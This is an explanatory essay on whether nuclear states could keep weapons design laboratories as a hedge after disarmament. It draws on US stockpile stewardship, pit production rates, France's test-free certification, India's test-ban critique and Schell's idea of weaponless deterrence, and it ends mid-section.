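# Keeping Weapons Design Laboratories as a Hedge After Nuclear Disarmament

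## What weapons design laboratories do and what it means to keep them

A weapons design laboratory designs nuclear warheads and certifies that they will work, while factories make them and armed forces hold them. Most disarmament proposals are about how many warheads each state keeps, who dismantles them, and how inspectors check. But a state could dismantle all its warheads and still employ the physicists and engineers who know how to design more. It would then have a hedge, a capability that lets it reverse disarmament if conditions worsen. Analysts have argued on and off since 1946 over whether hedges of this general kind would make a disarmed world safer.

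Reconstitution means rebuilding a nuclear arsenal after a state has reduced or eliminated it. Breakout is a state's rush, open or secret, to acquire what an agreement forbids. Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, lists six possible meanings of "zero" in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), ranging from a world in which a handful of countries still hold a few nearly useless bombs to one in which nobody wants nuclear weapons any more. The plainest definition is that no state possesses an assembled nuclear weapon. Under that definition, a country with a design laboratory, an idle factory and a vault full of plutonium is as fully disarmed as a country that has none of these.

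### From design to deployment

The process is easiest to follow in the United States, which publishes the most about it. In *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle* (2022), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for American warheads, divides a warhead's life into seven phases. In phase 1 officials sketch a concept and judge whether the weapon would survive and work. Phase 2 covers technical feasibility, then cost and schedule. In phase 3 engineers fully develop the warhead and test it against engineering standards. Phase 4 turns the design into a manufacturing process, with its tools and production line, and phase 5 produces the first units. In phase 6 the factories produce in quantity and the agency delivers finished warheads to the Department of Defense, which mounts them on missiles, submarines and bombers. Testing and maintenance continue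 throughout the warhead's service. Phase 7 is retirement and dismantlement. As of 2022 the last new type to enter production was the W88, in 1988. Since then the United States has mostly refurbished older types through a similar sequence.

Laboratories do most of the work up to phase 3, and factories take over from phase 4. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the work is divided among three laboratories and four plants. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear part of the warhead, which has two stages inside a case. The first stage is a plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by high explosives. The explosives crush the pit until a chain reaction starts, and the energy released sets off the second stage, which may contain uranium and lithium. Sandia, with sites in both states, designs the parts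 that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the warhead to its missile or bomb. Y-12 in Tennessee produces uranium and lithium parts. Savannah River in South Carolina processes tritium, a hydrogen isotope that decays and needs regular replacement. Kansas City makes the non-nuclear components, and Pantex in Texas assembles warheads and takes them apart.

As of October 2024, the three laboratories had about 35,600 permanent staff and the four plants about 24,750. Both figures include people who don't work on weapons, since the laboratories also do a good deal of other research and Savannah River handles radioactive waste. Still, keeping only the laboratories would mean keeping a substantial workforce.

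The work of laboratories and plants also overlaps. Los Alamos has its own plutonium facility, where NNSA intends to make 30 pits a year. An agreement that closed the plants but kept the laboratories would need a provision for that facility.

Only a laboratory can certify warheads, which means judging that they will explode as intended and repeating that judgement as their materials age. The United States used to rely partly on explosive tests, of which it conducted 1,054 before stopping in 1992. It now relies on stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation, experiment and inspection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), describes how a laboratory's four resources for this work fit together: staff, computer codes that model a nuclear explosion, records of past tests against which the staff check the codes, and facilities that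 generate new data. These facilities are lasers and accelerators that reproduce the temperatures and pressures of a detonation, and firing sites for hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments. In a hydrodynamic experiment, scientists replace the plutonium with a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction and watch how it flows under shock. In a subcritical experiment, they compress real plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction.

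These assets depend on each other. A code's predictions are only guesses if nobody can compare them with test results, and old test results are of little use to anyone who does not understand what the instruments were measuring. A state that kept its laboratory's files but dismissed the staff would therefore keep much less than half of the laboratory's capability.

Russia has two design laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, both in closed towns. China has the China Academy of Engineering Physics, based at Mianyang in Sichuan. Britain has the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, which both designs and makes warheads. In France, the military division of the atomic energy commission designs the weapons. Outsiders know much less about these laboratories than about the American ones. In *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, NNSA calls its own openness unique among nuclear weapon states,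 and most of the evidence on what laboratories can and cannot do is American as a result.

### How deep a hedge can go

A disarming state can stop at several points between a full arsenal and no capability, and the more capability it gives up, the longer it needs to rearm.

The shallowest hedge is a reserve of complete warheads, stored off their missiles. To rearm, a state would have to do little more than take them out of storage and mount them. Keeping such a reserve is not full disarmament, but it could bring several nuclear powers closer to it.

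One step down, the state takes its weapons apart and keeps the components. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on the subject in 1997, proposed that nuclear powers store missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads separately, so that they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Something like this has existed in India and Pakistan. Ford quotes James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, saying in 1993 that both countries could assemble weapons from components in a few days, and that he saw very little difference between that and having them assembled. Components are also easy to hide. In the mid-1990s the American weapons complex stockpiled some non-nuclear parts to maintain its supply while it closed old factories, and Ford points out that a state that wanted to cheat could store such parts almost anywhere.

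At the next level down, the state keeps no parts but has factories ready to make them. The time needed to rearm then depends on the size of the factory and how much plutonium and enriched uranium is available. A 1993 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a scenario in which major powers plan to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, perhaps one or two thousand, in a matter of months. States would start with unequal capacity. Russia continually remakes its warheads, while the United States built its own once and then monitored them, so Russia can probably make pits in far larger numbers.

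If the factories go too and only the laboratories remain, a state still has designs and people able to certify them, but it must build a production line before there is anything to certify. The one real example of this was slow. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made hundreds of pits a year until it shut in 1989, and by NNSA's own account the technical means of making them then atrophied. More than three decades later, with the laboratories open throughout, the agency is still working its way back to a required 80 a year, to come from Los Alamos and a new plant at Savannah River. A frightened government would need less time, because the United States had thousands of warheads throughout and little reason to hurry, but the example does show that keeping a design laboratory does not preserve the ability to manufacture weapons. Laboratories do not supply the nuclear material either. The United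 States last enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and gets what it needs from dismantled warheads, so what a disarmed state did with its old uranium and plutonium could matter as much as what it did with its laboratories. Testing a new design would add further delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Nevada site maintains the ability to resume explosive tests within 36 months of a presidential order.

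The minimal hedge consists only of people and documents, and every former nuclear power would have it whether it wanted to or not. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that inspectors could never prove that a state had destroyed every sensitive document, and that nobody can destroy what designers know without grossly violating human rights. Inspectors could read what former designers publish and perhaps watch them more closely, though that would intrude on their privacy. If much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down, this hedge lasts only as long as the generation of designers who have that skill.

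Perkovich and Acton name two positions on this scale. A virtual arsenal consists of fissile material, trained workers and production facilities kept near readiness, so that a state could produce weapons within days or weeks. They trace the idea to the journalist Jonathan Schell, who in 1984 called it weaponless deterrence, in which each state refrains from breakout because it knows the others can rearm. A surge capability is the minimal version, for a state content with a more passive hedge, and would take months to produce weapons. They think a virtual arsenal might deter breakout and might also keep a nuclear power's allies from seeking bombs, but they doubt that a surge capability would restrain those allies as effectively.

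A design laboratory with no factory and no stock of material might be part of a surge capability, but it is not one by itself, and it is not a virtual arsenal. Much of the writing about hedges after disarmament concerns virtual arsenals, and an argument about weapons that could be ready in two weeks may not apply to a laboratory whose weapons are years away.

### Deliberate hedges and by-products

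Ford instead divides the field by purpose. He calls deliberately maintaining a capacity to produce nuclear weapons, in order to respond to another state's breakout or the discovery of a hidden cache, "countervailing reconstitution". Capacity that a state maintains as a matter of policy, for deterrence, is "Tier One". "Tier Two" is the capacity a state has anyway because it runs reactors, reprocesses fuel and trains nuclear engineers. Many states have some Tier Two capacity. Brad Roberts, writing in Mazarr's volume, counted perhaps 40 countries technically capable of building a bomb, and 22 that possessed or controlled separated plutonium.

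By-products can have effects too. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, flew to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government about its alliance with the United States. Japan's foreign minister then said his country was not considering nuclear weapons. Ford sees this as a case of a state already gaining some security from weapons it had never built.

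A warhead laboratory is hard to place wholly in Tier One because some of its equipment has civilian uses, even though warhead design itself, unlike enrichment, has none. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, for example, fires lasers at small targets to produce fusion. This is civilian science, but NNSA also values it for knowledge that once came only from explosive tests. A disarmed state could keep such a machine and the physicists who run it, and describe the work, perhaps accurately, as energy research.

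States would probably want the deliberate kind, at least for a while. Perkovich and Acton expect opposition parties in democracies to attack any government that gave up its last weapons without a way to rebuild them, and governments to demand a hedge in advance to head off such attacks. They note that South Africa, the only country to have eliminated an arsenal it built itself, did so in secret. They also expect the laboratories and their patrons to lobby for the laboratories' survival, "whatever the strategic pros and cons". Once one nuclear power insisted on a hedge, the rest would either copy it or refuse to finish disarming.

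### Insurance or preparation

A laboratory kept as insurance against cheating has to maintain its skills. It recruits and trains young designers, runs its computer codes, conducts experiments, and perhaps rehearses what it would do in an emergency. A state that meant to cheat would want its laboratory to do exactly the same things, so a rival cannot tell from the laboratory's work whether the government intends to cheat.

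Inspectors can monitor a factory more easily than a design laboratory, because making a pit uses up measured plutonium and leaves an object behind, while a laboratory produces calculations. Ford, writing about reconstitution programmes in general, argues that staff need repeated drills to maintain their skills, that inspectors would have to distinguish those drills from real rearmament, and that an exercise held during a tense period could set off the race the programme was meant to prevent. Even a state's own leaders may be unable to say what a laboratory will be used for in the long run, since one government can intend it only as insurance and the next can use it for something else.

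Closing the laboratory would remove some of this suspicion, but perhaps not all. Perkovich and Acton worry that other countries might accuse a former nuclear power of retaining an illicit capacity in the form of expertise, and that accusation could be credible even against a state with no laboratory.

The same question comes up with artificial intelligence. Developers create a large AI model in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips process data, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A training moratorium would be an agreed ban on runs above a set amount of computation. Unless its terms went further, it would leave in place the researchers, their methods, the chips and every model already trained. It would also allow algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach a given capability with less computation. An AI company under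 such a ban would be closer to a virtual arsenal than to a bare design laboratory, because the chips needed for a banned run would still be in place.

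## Laboratories as a substitute for reserve warheads

The United States already uses its weapons laboratories as a hedge, though it still has thousands of warheads. It keeps some on missiles and at bomber bases and stores the rest as a reserve against two risks. The armed forces might need to replace a type of warhead that develops a serious fault, or they might want to add warheads to missiles that have room for more if relations with Russia or China collapse. Presidents of both parties have held that good laboratories, backed by factories, could cover the same risks and so let the country own fewer warheads without being less safe.

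During the Cold War, the United States relied on its laboratories and plants rather than on a significant reserve of warheads, as Gates and Bodman (2008) point out in *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, a paper they signed as secretaries of defense and energy. The country built warheads to last 10 to 15 years and replaced them with new designs, so if a type failed, the laboratories and plants could deal with it quickly. That ended between 1989 and 1993, when the Rocky Flats pit plant closed, President George H. W. Bush halted the development and production of warheads, and President Clinton extended a moratorium on nuclear tests indefinitely. The country could no longer make replacements, so it stored old warheads. Later governments have wanted to restore the ability to make replacements and keep fewer warheads in reserve.

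### Certifying warheads without tests

Bush signed the moratorium on nuclear testing into law in October 1992, days after the last American test. The Department of Energy was short of money and chose to protect the laboratories at the expense of the factories. *Responsive Infrastructure* (Scheber, 2025) quotes the department's senior officials as arguing that "the body will die without a head." This choice led to the stockpile stewardship program.

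The work starts at the Pantex plant, where technicians dismantle a few warheads of each type, originally about eleven, withdrawn every year. They look for corroded metal, cracked explosive, leaking gas and changes in the plutonium. The inspection destroys some warheads, and the stockpile includes spares to replace them. Technicians rebuild others with inert material in place of the nuclear parts, and the armed forces fly these on missiles or drop them from aircraft to test the fuzes and firing systems.

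When an inspector finds a defect in a warhead, a laboratory has to decide whether it matters. Designers use computer codes to estimate how the warhead would perform with the defect, then compare the margin, M, with the uncertainty, U. The margin is the gap between the expected performance and the minimum the weapon needs. For a warhead's first stage, that minimum is the energy required to set off the second stage. The uncertainty covers whatever might make the estimate wrong, such as flaws in the code, variation in manufacture and ageing. Suppose the first stage should release 10 arbitrary units of energy and the second needs 7, so M is 3. If U is 1.5, the ratio M/U is 2, and designers can be confident that the warhead would work. If years of repairs raise U to 3, the ratio falls to 1 and they can no longer be confident.

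A laboratory can respond by raising the margin (M) or reducing the uncertainty (U). Replacing the tritium in a warhead more often raises M. Experiments reduce U by revealing errors in the codes. The laboratories have conducted subcritical experiments in Nevada since 1997. In December 2022 the laser at Livermore's National Ignition Facility delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This gave designers a small burning plasma to compare with their calculations. If a part is wearing out, the laboratories design a replacement and the plants fit it, in what NNSA calls a life extension programme.

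Each yearly cycle ends with a formal assessment, in which the three laboratory directors write to the secretaries of energy and defense about whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. The head of Strategic Command, which would fire the weapons, gives a separate opinion, and the secretaries report to the president. In nearly thirty years of these letters, no problem has led to a test.

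Gates and Bodman thought the programme had largely succeeded, but they reported the directors' doubts about the long run. Cold War designers left small margins (M), and uncertainty (U) grows as each refurbishment takes a warhead a little further from the version that the tests validated. Scheber, who wants a larger weapons complex, also calls the laboratories a success story but thinks they rely too heavily on simulation. He quotes an experienced designer as saying, "The codes always lie." Another designer wanted about twelve hydrodynamic experiments a year, but the laboratories conducted four in 2013 and seven in 2014. The main facility at Los Alamos conducted four in 2023. Scheber argues that without more of these experiments, young designers may not learn when to distrust the computer.

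### Clinton's conditions for a test ban

In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty against all nuclear explosions, however small. He attached six conditions, which officials called safeguards A to F. The first was stockpile stewardship, with a broad programme of experiments. The second was to maintain modern laboratories and research in "theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology" that would attract and keep scientists. The third was to maintain the ability to resume testing if the United States ever left the treaty. Two more dealt with monitoring other countries. Under the last, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the secretaries of energy and defense could no longer certify a type of warhead they considered critical.

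The second condition protected the laboratories, including their research beyond what the existing warheads needed, for the sake of their staff. It was close to a promise that the United States would remain able to design weapons for as long as it did not test them.

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with opponents citing, among other reasons, doubts about whether stewardship would work. The United States has since observed the testing moratorium without ratifying the treaty. It has also broadly kept to the safeguards, of which test readiness has been the weakest. In 2002 a panel under John Foster, a former director of Livermore, told Congress that needing two to three years to prepare a test was no use in an emergency, and that the preparation time should be between three months and a year. In 2025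 Scheber called for cutting it from the present 36 months to 24.

### From "lead and hedge" to responsive infrastructure

The Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review set out a policy of "lead and hedge". The United States would lead by reducing its deployed weapons, and hedge by storing many of the warheads it removed from missiles and keeping the ability to put them back. The laboratories were to maintain both the deployed and the stored warheads.

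George W. Bush's nuclear review of December 2001 gave the laboratories a larger role. American strategists had long used the word "triad" for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The review replaced it with a new triad of strike forces (nuclear and conventional), defences, and a responsive infrastructure, meaning laboratories and plants able to fix, redesign or produce warheads quickly enough to replace those in reserve. According to Scheber, the new triad was supposed to be in place within ten years.

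The 2008 paper by Gates and Bodman has the fullest account of the trade-off between stored warheads and infrastructure. They wanted to rely more on infrastructure, but until it was proven to work, and above all to be able to make pits, they meant to keep more warheads than they would otherwise want. If laboratories and factories replaced reserve warheads entirely, deterring a rival would depend partly on weapons that did not exist yet, a limited form of what Schell called weaponless deterrence.

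The plan centered on the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Designers would give up some compactness for a larger performance margin, parts that were easier to make and fewer hazardous materials. The laboratory directors believed they could certify the warhead without a nuclear test. Once enough of the new warheads were in service, the military could retire much of the reserve it kept in case old ones failed. The project would also give younger designers a warhead to design.

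Congress refused to fund the warhead in the 2008 budget, and the Obama administration dropped it in 2009. Many members of Congress wanted to see a nuclear strategy before they paid for a new weapon. The technical case had also weakened. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, recall that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least a century. Gates and Bodman themselves gave a minimum of 85 to 100 years.

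Obama's 2010 review kept the bargain but without the new warhead. It said that investment in stewardship and infrastructure would let the United States stop holding large numbers of non-deployed warheads against technical or geopolitical surprise, and so make major cuts in its stockpile. Kimball and Thielmann, in *Obama's NPR*, welcomed the commitment not to develop new warheads and to use only nuclear components based on tested designs. They also noted a possible loophole, that a president could approve replacement components if they came from a tested design. To pay for the policy, the administration asked for a little over $7 billion for weapons work in 2011, 10 per cent more than the year before.

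By 2015 Congress had concluded that laboratories would lose the ability to design new warheads if they only extended the lives of old ones. It created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which requires NNSA to exercise continually the skills needed to "conceptualize, study, design, develop, engineer, certify, produce, and deploy nuclear weapons". This is as close as American law comes to funding design ability as a hedge independent of any particular warhead. The program has achieved little so far. Scheber found that NNSA's annual reports acknowledged the instruction but listed no specific actions to carry it out, and that for decades nobody had taken a new design from concept to prototype.

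### How long 400 new warheads would take

Whether laboratories and factories can replace a reserve depends mostly on how fast they can produce warheads. The law requires NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year. At that rate, making pits for 400 warheads, one for each land-based missile the United States deploys, would take five years.

That assumes a factory already running at full capacity. Gates and Bodman published a table of when the United States would finish replacing its whole stockpile at various production rates if it had started in 2008. At 80 pits a year, it would replace 2,500 warheads by 2052, 3,500 by 2066 and 4,500 by 2080. Each extra thousand warheads adds 14 years rather than 12.5 because they assumed that a new plant would operate at 90 per cent of its capacity, or 72 pits a year. Subtracting the production time from each date leaves about nine years, which they allowed for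 building the plant and raising its output to that rate. On those assumptions, 400 warheads would take about five and a half years with a working plant and roughly fifteen without one.

| Pits per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to make 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Los Alamos, 2008 | 40 |
| 30 | Current target for Los Alamos alone | 13 |
| 80 | Current legal requirement | 5 |
| 180 | House committee's proposed requirement for 2050 | 2.2 |
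| 205 | Largest output that NNSA is studying | 2 |

Stored warheads can be deployed sooner than new ones can be built, but deploying them in large numbers also takes time. Gates and Bodman thought that commanders could bring the deployed force to full alert within weeks or months, while a significant increase in the number of deployed warheads would take "a few years, at a minimum". A working factory that made 80 pits a year could therefore be an alternative to the reserve if a president needed a few hundred more warheads and had several years' warning, but not if a fault disabled a whole type of warhead already on patrol.

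Warhead production can be limited by the supply of second stages, tritium and assembly capacity, as well as pits. However, Pantex stores thousands of pits from dismantled weapons, and laboratories could certify some of them for use in different warheads. This would make a shortage of new pits less serious and increase reliance on the laboratories' judgement.

### What the United States actually traded

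Gates and Bodman report that a 2004 study recommended cutting the stockpile by more than 40 per cent by 2012, and that Bush approved the cut and later went further. By NNSA's count, the stockpile then fell from 5,113 warheads in September 2009 to 3,748 in September 2023.

But the government made these cuts before it had the factories that were supposed to allow them. In 2015 NNSA still planned to be making 50 to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos by 2023. According to Scheber, the date for reaching 80 a year has slipped to about 2035. So new factories didn't replace any of the reserve. Warheads left the stockpile because planners no longer sized the force against an immediate Russian threat, and because stewardship had given them enough confidence in the remaining warheads to need fewer spares. The laboratories probably did replace some of the reserve, through better diagnosis.

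The United States has also kept its reserve, despite thirty years of plans to replace stored warheads with infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists, which compiles unofficial counts, estimated in 2025 that the country had about 1,770 deployed warheads and 1,930 in reserve, which put more than half of the stockpile in storage.

In 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex to win Senate votes for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited deployed weapons. Senators who distrusted arms control got funding for laboratories and factories in return for accepting a limit on deployed warheads. The treaty did not limit reserve warheads.

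### The American complex in late 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the agency requested $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal 2027. That is 35 per cent more than the regular budget for 2026, but only about 13 per cent more if the 2026 total includes the $3.9 billion that Congress provided in a separate law. It is nearly four times what Obama requested for 2011, without adjusting for inflation. Congress may not approve the full amount. In July 2026 a House appropriations bill would have given the agency as a whole 17 per cent less than it requested.

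The request also reverses the priorities of the 1990s. Funding to modernise the factories would rise by 65 per cent to $8.8 billion, while the account that pays for most laboratory research would rise by 38 per cent to $4.6 billion. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, told senators that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons.

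Pit production is still the slowest part. Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, writes in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025) that production has restarted but must grow a great deal, while Scheber considers the country to have no operational capacity. The Department of Energy aims to make 80 pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible". On 15 October 2026 it approved full construction of the main building of the Savannah River pit plant (Defense Daily, *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*). The baseline cost of that building alone is $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). NNSA is already considering higher output. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft environmental study released in April covers up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos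 and 125 at Savannah River, although national policy is still 30 and 50.

Ageing does not easily explain this demand. Spaulding and Asplund report that when JASON re-examined plutonium in 2025, it found slow ageing and no imminent risk to a stockpile whose pits are about 37 to 48 years old. JASON still recommended restoring production, to have options if problems appeared later. Two NNSA officials gave senators a more direct reason. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets* quotes their statement that the W87-1 and W93, warheads now in development, were "setting the pace and quantity for pit production now".

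Designers have more to do than at any time since the Cold War. NNSA is running seven warhead programmes at once, and Liang reports that it plans to move the W93 into full engineering development in 2027. It is asking for $499 million for a "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme, which would design and prototype new systems, and $100 million for a separate budget line that may cover three more weapons, one of which is probably a bomb for destroying bunkers. Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program for this kind of work, but the current work is on a larger scale and is meant to produce actual weapons.

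Between 1994 and 2010, officials presented strong laboratories as a way to own fewer warheads. Budil has since argued that China's expansion has created a three-sided nuclear world and that the United States has to design and field new systems faster. On that view, laboratories and factories supplement the reserve instead of replacing it.

Testing policy is less clear. In October 2025 President Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the military, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions, while others thought it meant missile tests. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plan did not involve nuclear explosions.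 ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that the 2027 budget request has no line for them. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve detection of other countries' secret nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported in October that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

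Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought a return to full testing would backfire, because other countries would test too and catch up with the United States in nuclear knowledge. The United States has the records of more than a thousand tests and some of the best machines for interpreting them, so it keeps its lead if no one tests.

### France keeps its designers

France went further than the United States in giving up physical capacity. After a last series of six tests in Polynesia in 1995 and 1996, President Jacques Chirac ended testing for good and France dismantled the test site. France stopped making plutonium for weapons at Marcoule in 1992 and enriching uranium for weapons at Pierrelatte in 1996, and it began dismantling the plants at both places. In 1998 France and Britain became the first nuclear powers to ratify the test ban.

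France kept its design laboratories and spent billions of euros on a simulation programme to keep them working. The programme includes supercomputers near Paris, X-ray machines at Valduc in Burgundy, which Britain now shares, and the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, which serves much the same purpose as Livermore's laser.

As part of the plan, French designers used the last tests to validate what they called a robust design, with enough margin to tolerate small changes. They then based two new warheads on it, one for aircraft and one for submarines, which entered service between 2009 and 2016 without further tests. France thus raised the margin, M, while it could still test. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was an attempt to raise M fifteen years after the last American test, relying on calculations.

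The French case shows that a state can close its test site and its sources of new nuclear material, and let outsiders watch, while its laboratories continue to certify weapons and even introduce new ones. But France also kept a deployed arsenal, a stock of plutonium and uranium, and a working warhead factory at Valduc, so it is not an example of keeping laboratories alone. It gave up the ability to expand its arsenal far beyond what its existing nuclear material would allow.

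### The charge that stewardship is weapons development

To countries without such laboratories, all of this could look like a way to continue the arms race without testing. India made that complaint during the test ban negotiations in Geneva. It had called for an end to tests since 1954, but in 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not sign the draft, which prohibited only explosions. India argued that the nuclear powers had already finished the tests they needed and could go on refining their weapons by computer and in the laboratory, while everyone else would have to stop where they were. It wanted a treaty that also banned these methods and committed the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date.

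India's other reasons for refusing included a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect without India's ratification, and a wish to keep its options open. When India tested weapons in May 1998, its government said the data would improve its computer simulations and help it conduct subcritical experiments if it chose to. India evidently believed its own claims about the value of these methods and wanted them for itself.

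American critics made a similar case. In 1997 Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in their report *End Run* that the stewardship programme would allow laboratories to design new weapons under a test ban. The B61-11, a bomb delivered to the Air Force that year, soon gave them an example. The laboratories had adapted it to penetrate the ground before exploding, but officials did not count it as a new weapon because it used existing nuclear parts. Congress later wrote a similar test into law. Kimball and Thielmann explain that a weapon is new under this law only if its pit or its second stage is of a kind not already in the stockpile or in production. By that definition, a laboratory can give a bomb a new military use without developing a new weapon.

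The laboratories have replied that the treaty bans explosions and that they don't cause any. They argue that ageing warheads need repeated certification, which only people who understand weapons design can provide. They have also said that computer codes are reliable only for designs close to those already tested, so nobody could rely on a radically new weapon without testing it. Scheber's complaint supports them on one point, because advocates of a stronger arsenal would not have spent years protesting that stewardship exercised only some of a designer's skills if it were full-scale weapons development in disguise.

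Both sides accept that the same staff and machines can maintain an old warhead or develop a modified one, and that governments decide which to do. The laboratories' reply was fairly convincing between 2010 and 2016, when the American government chose not to develop new warheads. It is less convincing now, because the directors said in 2008 that they could certify a replacement warhead without testing it, and NNSA is now asking for money to design several new weapons while the testing moratorium continues. India predicted in 1996 that laboratories would let the nuclear powers go on developing weapons under a test ban. That has turned out to be largely right, at least for weapons that stay close to tested designs.

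## The case for keeping laboratories at zero

In all the policies described so far, laboratories support an existing arsenal, but at zero they would have none to support. The main argument for keeping them anyway is that a state has little reason to cheat if it expects others to rearm before it gains anything. People have made this argument since 1946, but most had factories, nuclear material or stored components in mind, and only part of their reasoning applies to laboratories.

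### Matching one seizure with another

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep safer work, such as small research reactors.

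This plan was weak because every plant has to stand in some country, whose army could seize it. The consultants thought United Nations guards could only be a token force. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among the powers, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others could seize their own and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". At the time, all the plants were in the United States, and other countries could only trust the Americans or build bombs in secret.

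Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons, because it would have to purify the fuel and build a bomb factory. Seizing a plant that made purer material would presumably have been quicker. This balance depended on plants and material, so laboratories alone would not have created it. Nations would not have had weapons laboratories anyway, because the plan treated research on atomic explosives as too dangerous to leave to them. It listed Los Alamos among the assets that the United States would have to close, transfer to the Authority or see others duplicate.

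### Kahn's mobilisation base

The American strategist Herman Kahn applied similar reasoning to arms control in general. As Ford recounts, Kahn argued in 1960 that a "mobilization base", the capacity to expand forces quickly, would be especially valuable under an arms control agreement. A country that could respond to a violation with a rapid build-up would make cheating unprofitable, because the violator would have to pay for an arms race and might finish no further ahead than when it started. Kahn later wrote that an effective base would make this penalty "very credible to any Soviet leaders" thinking of breaking a treaty.

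But Kahn wanted the base in addition to an arsenal. He thought complete disarmament would be "hopelessly unstable" unless someone found a way to deal with hidden weapons. Hiding ten extra warheads adds only 1 per cent to an arsenal of 1,000, and a rival with 1,000 of its own has time to respond. After complete disarmament, ten hidden warheads would be the only ones in the world.

Inspectors would find it hard to rule out a hidden cache. Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, points out that nuclear powers cannot fully account for the material they produced over several decades. Most of the missing material was probably lost in old buildings or the environment, but inspectors could not be sure. A hedge at zero might therefore have to deter a state that already had weapons, and a laboratory with no factory is poorly suited to that.

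### Schell's weaponless deterrence

Jonathan Schell arrived at the idea in 1978, in a conversation with William Shawn, his editor at *The New Yorker*, and set it out fully in *The Abolition* in 1984. He wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons without founding a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. Schell thought disarmament was possible because people cannot unlearn how to build a bomb, a fact usually raised as an objection to it. The same knowledge that lets one state cheat also lets the others respond. As Ford quotes him, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

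These three pairs describe hedges ranging from something close to a virtual arsenal to only the knowledge that every former nuclear power would have anyway. Schell, who did not rely on equations, wanted the agreement to permit and regulate "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms", with each state at a defined level of readiness. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* adds that he put the abolition agreement after a freeze on existing arsenals and before the building of strategic defences. Such defences could help his scheme by stopping a small number of hidden weapons while other states rearmed.

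In October 1984 The New York Review of Books printed an exchange about how long rearming would take, between a reader, John Clarke, and Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government who had reviewed Schell's book. Clarke understood Schell to hope that states could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman answered that a country which had got rid of all its weapons could not do this, and that this was one reason no nuclear power would disarm. Zuckerman was surely right about a state that kept only its laboratories, as the slow return of American pit production suggests. A state that also kept a working factory and a stock of plutonium might come much closer to a month. Laboratories therefore have a place in Schell's proposal, but they would not be enough on their own.

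Schell still held the basic view 25 years later, in a published debate with Perkovich and Acton. In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell argues that if a power like Russia broke an abolition agreement, the United States could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. In the same essay he calls for further steps "below zero" after the last weapon has gone, ending with a law that makes possession a crime against humanity. The two positions are in some tension, because any steps below zero that closed factories or laboratories would weaken the threat to rearm, which he thought was the only answer to a great power that cheated.

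### Research, factories and stored components

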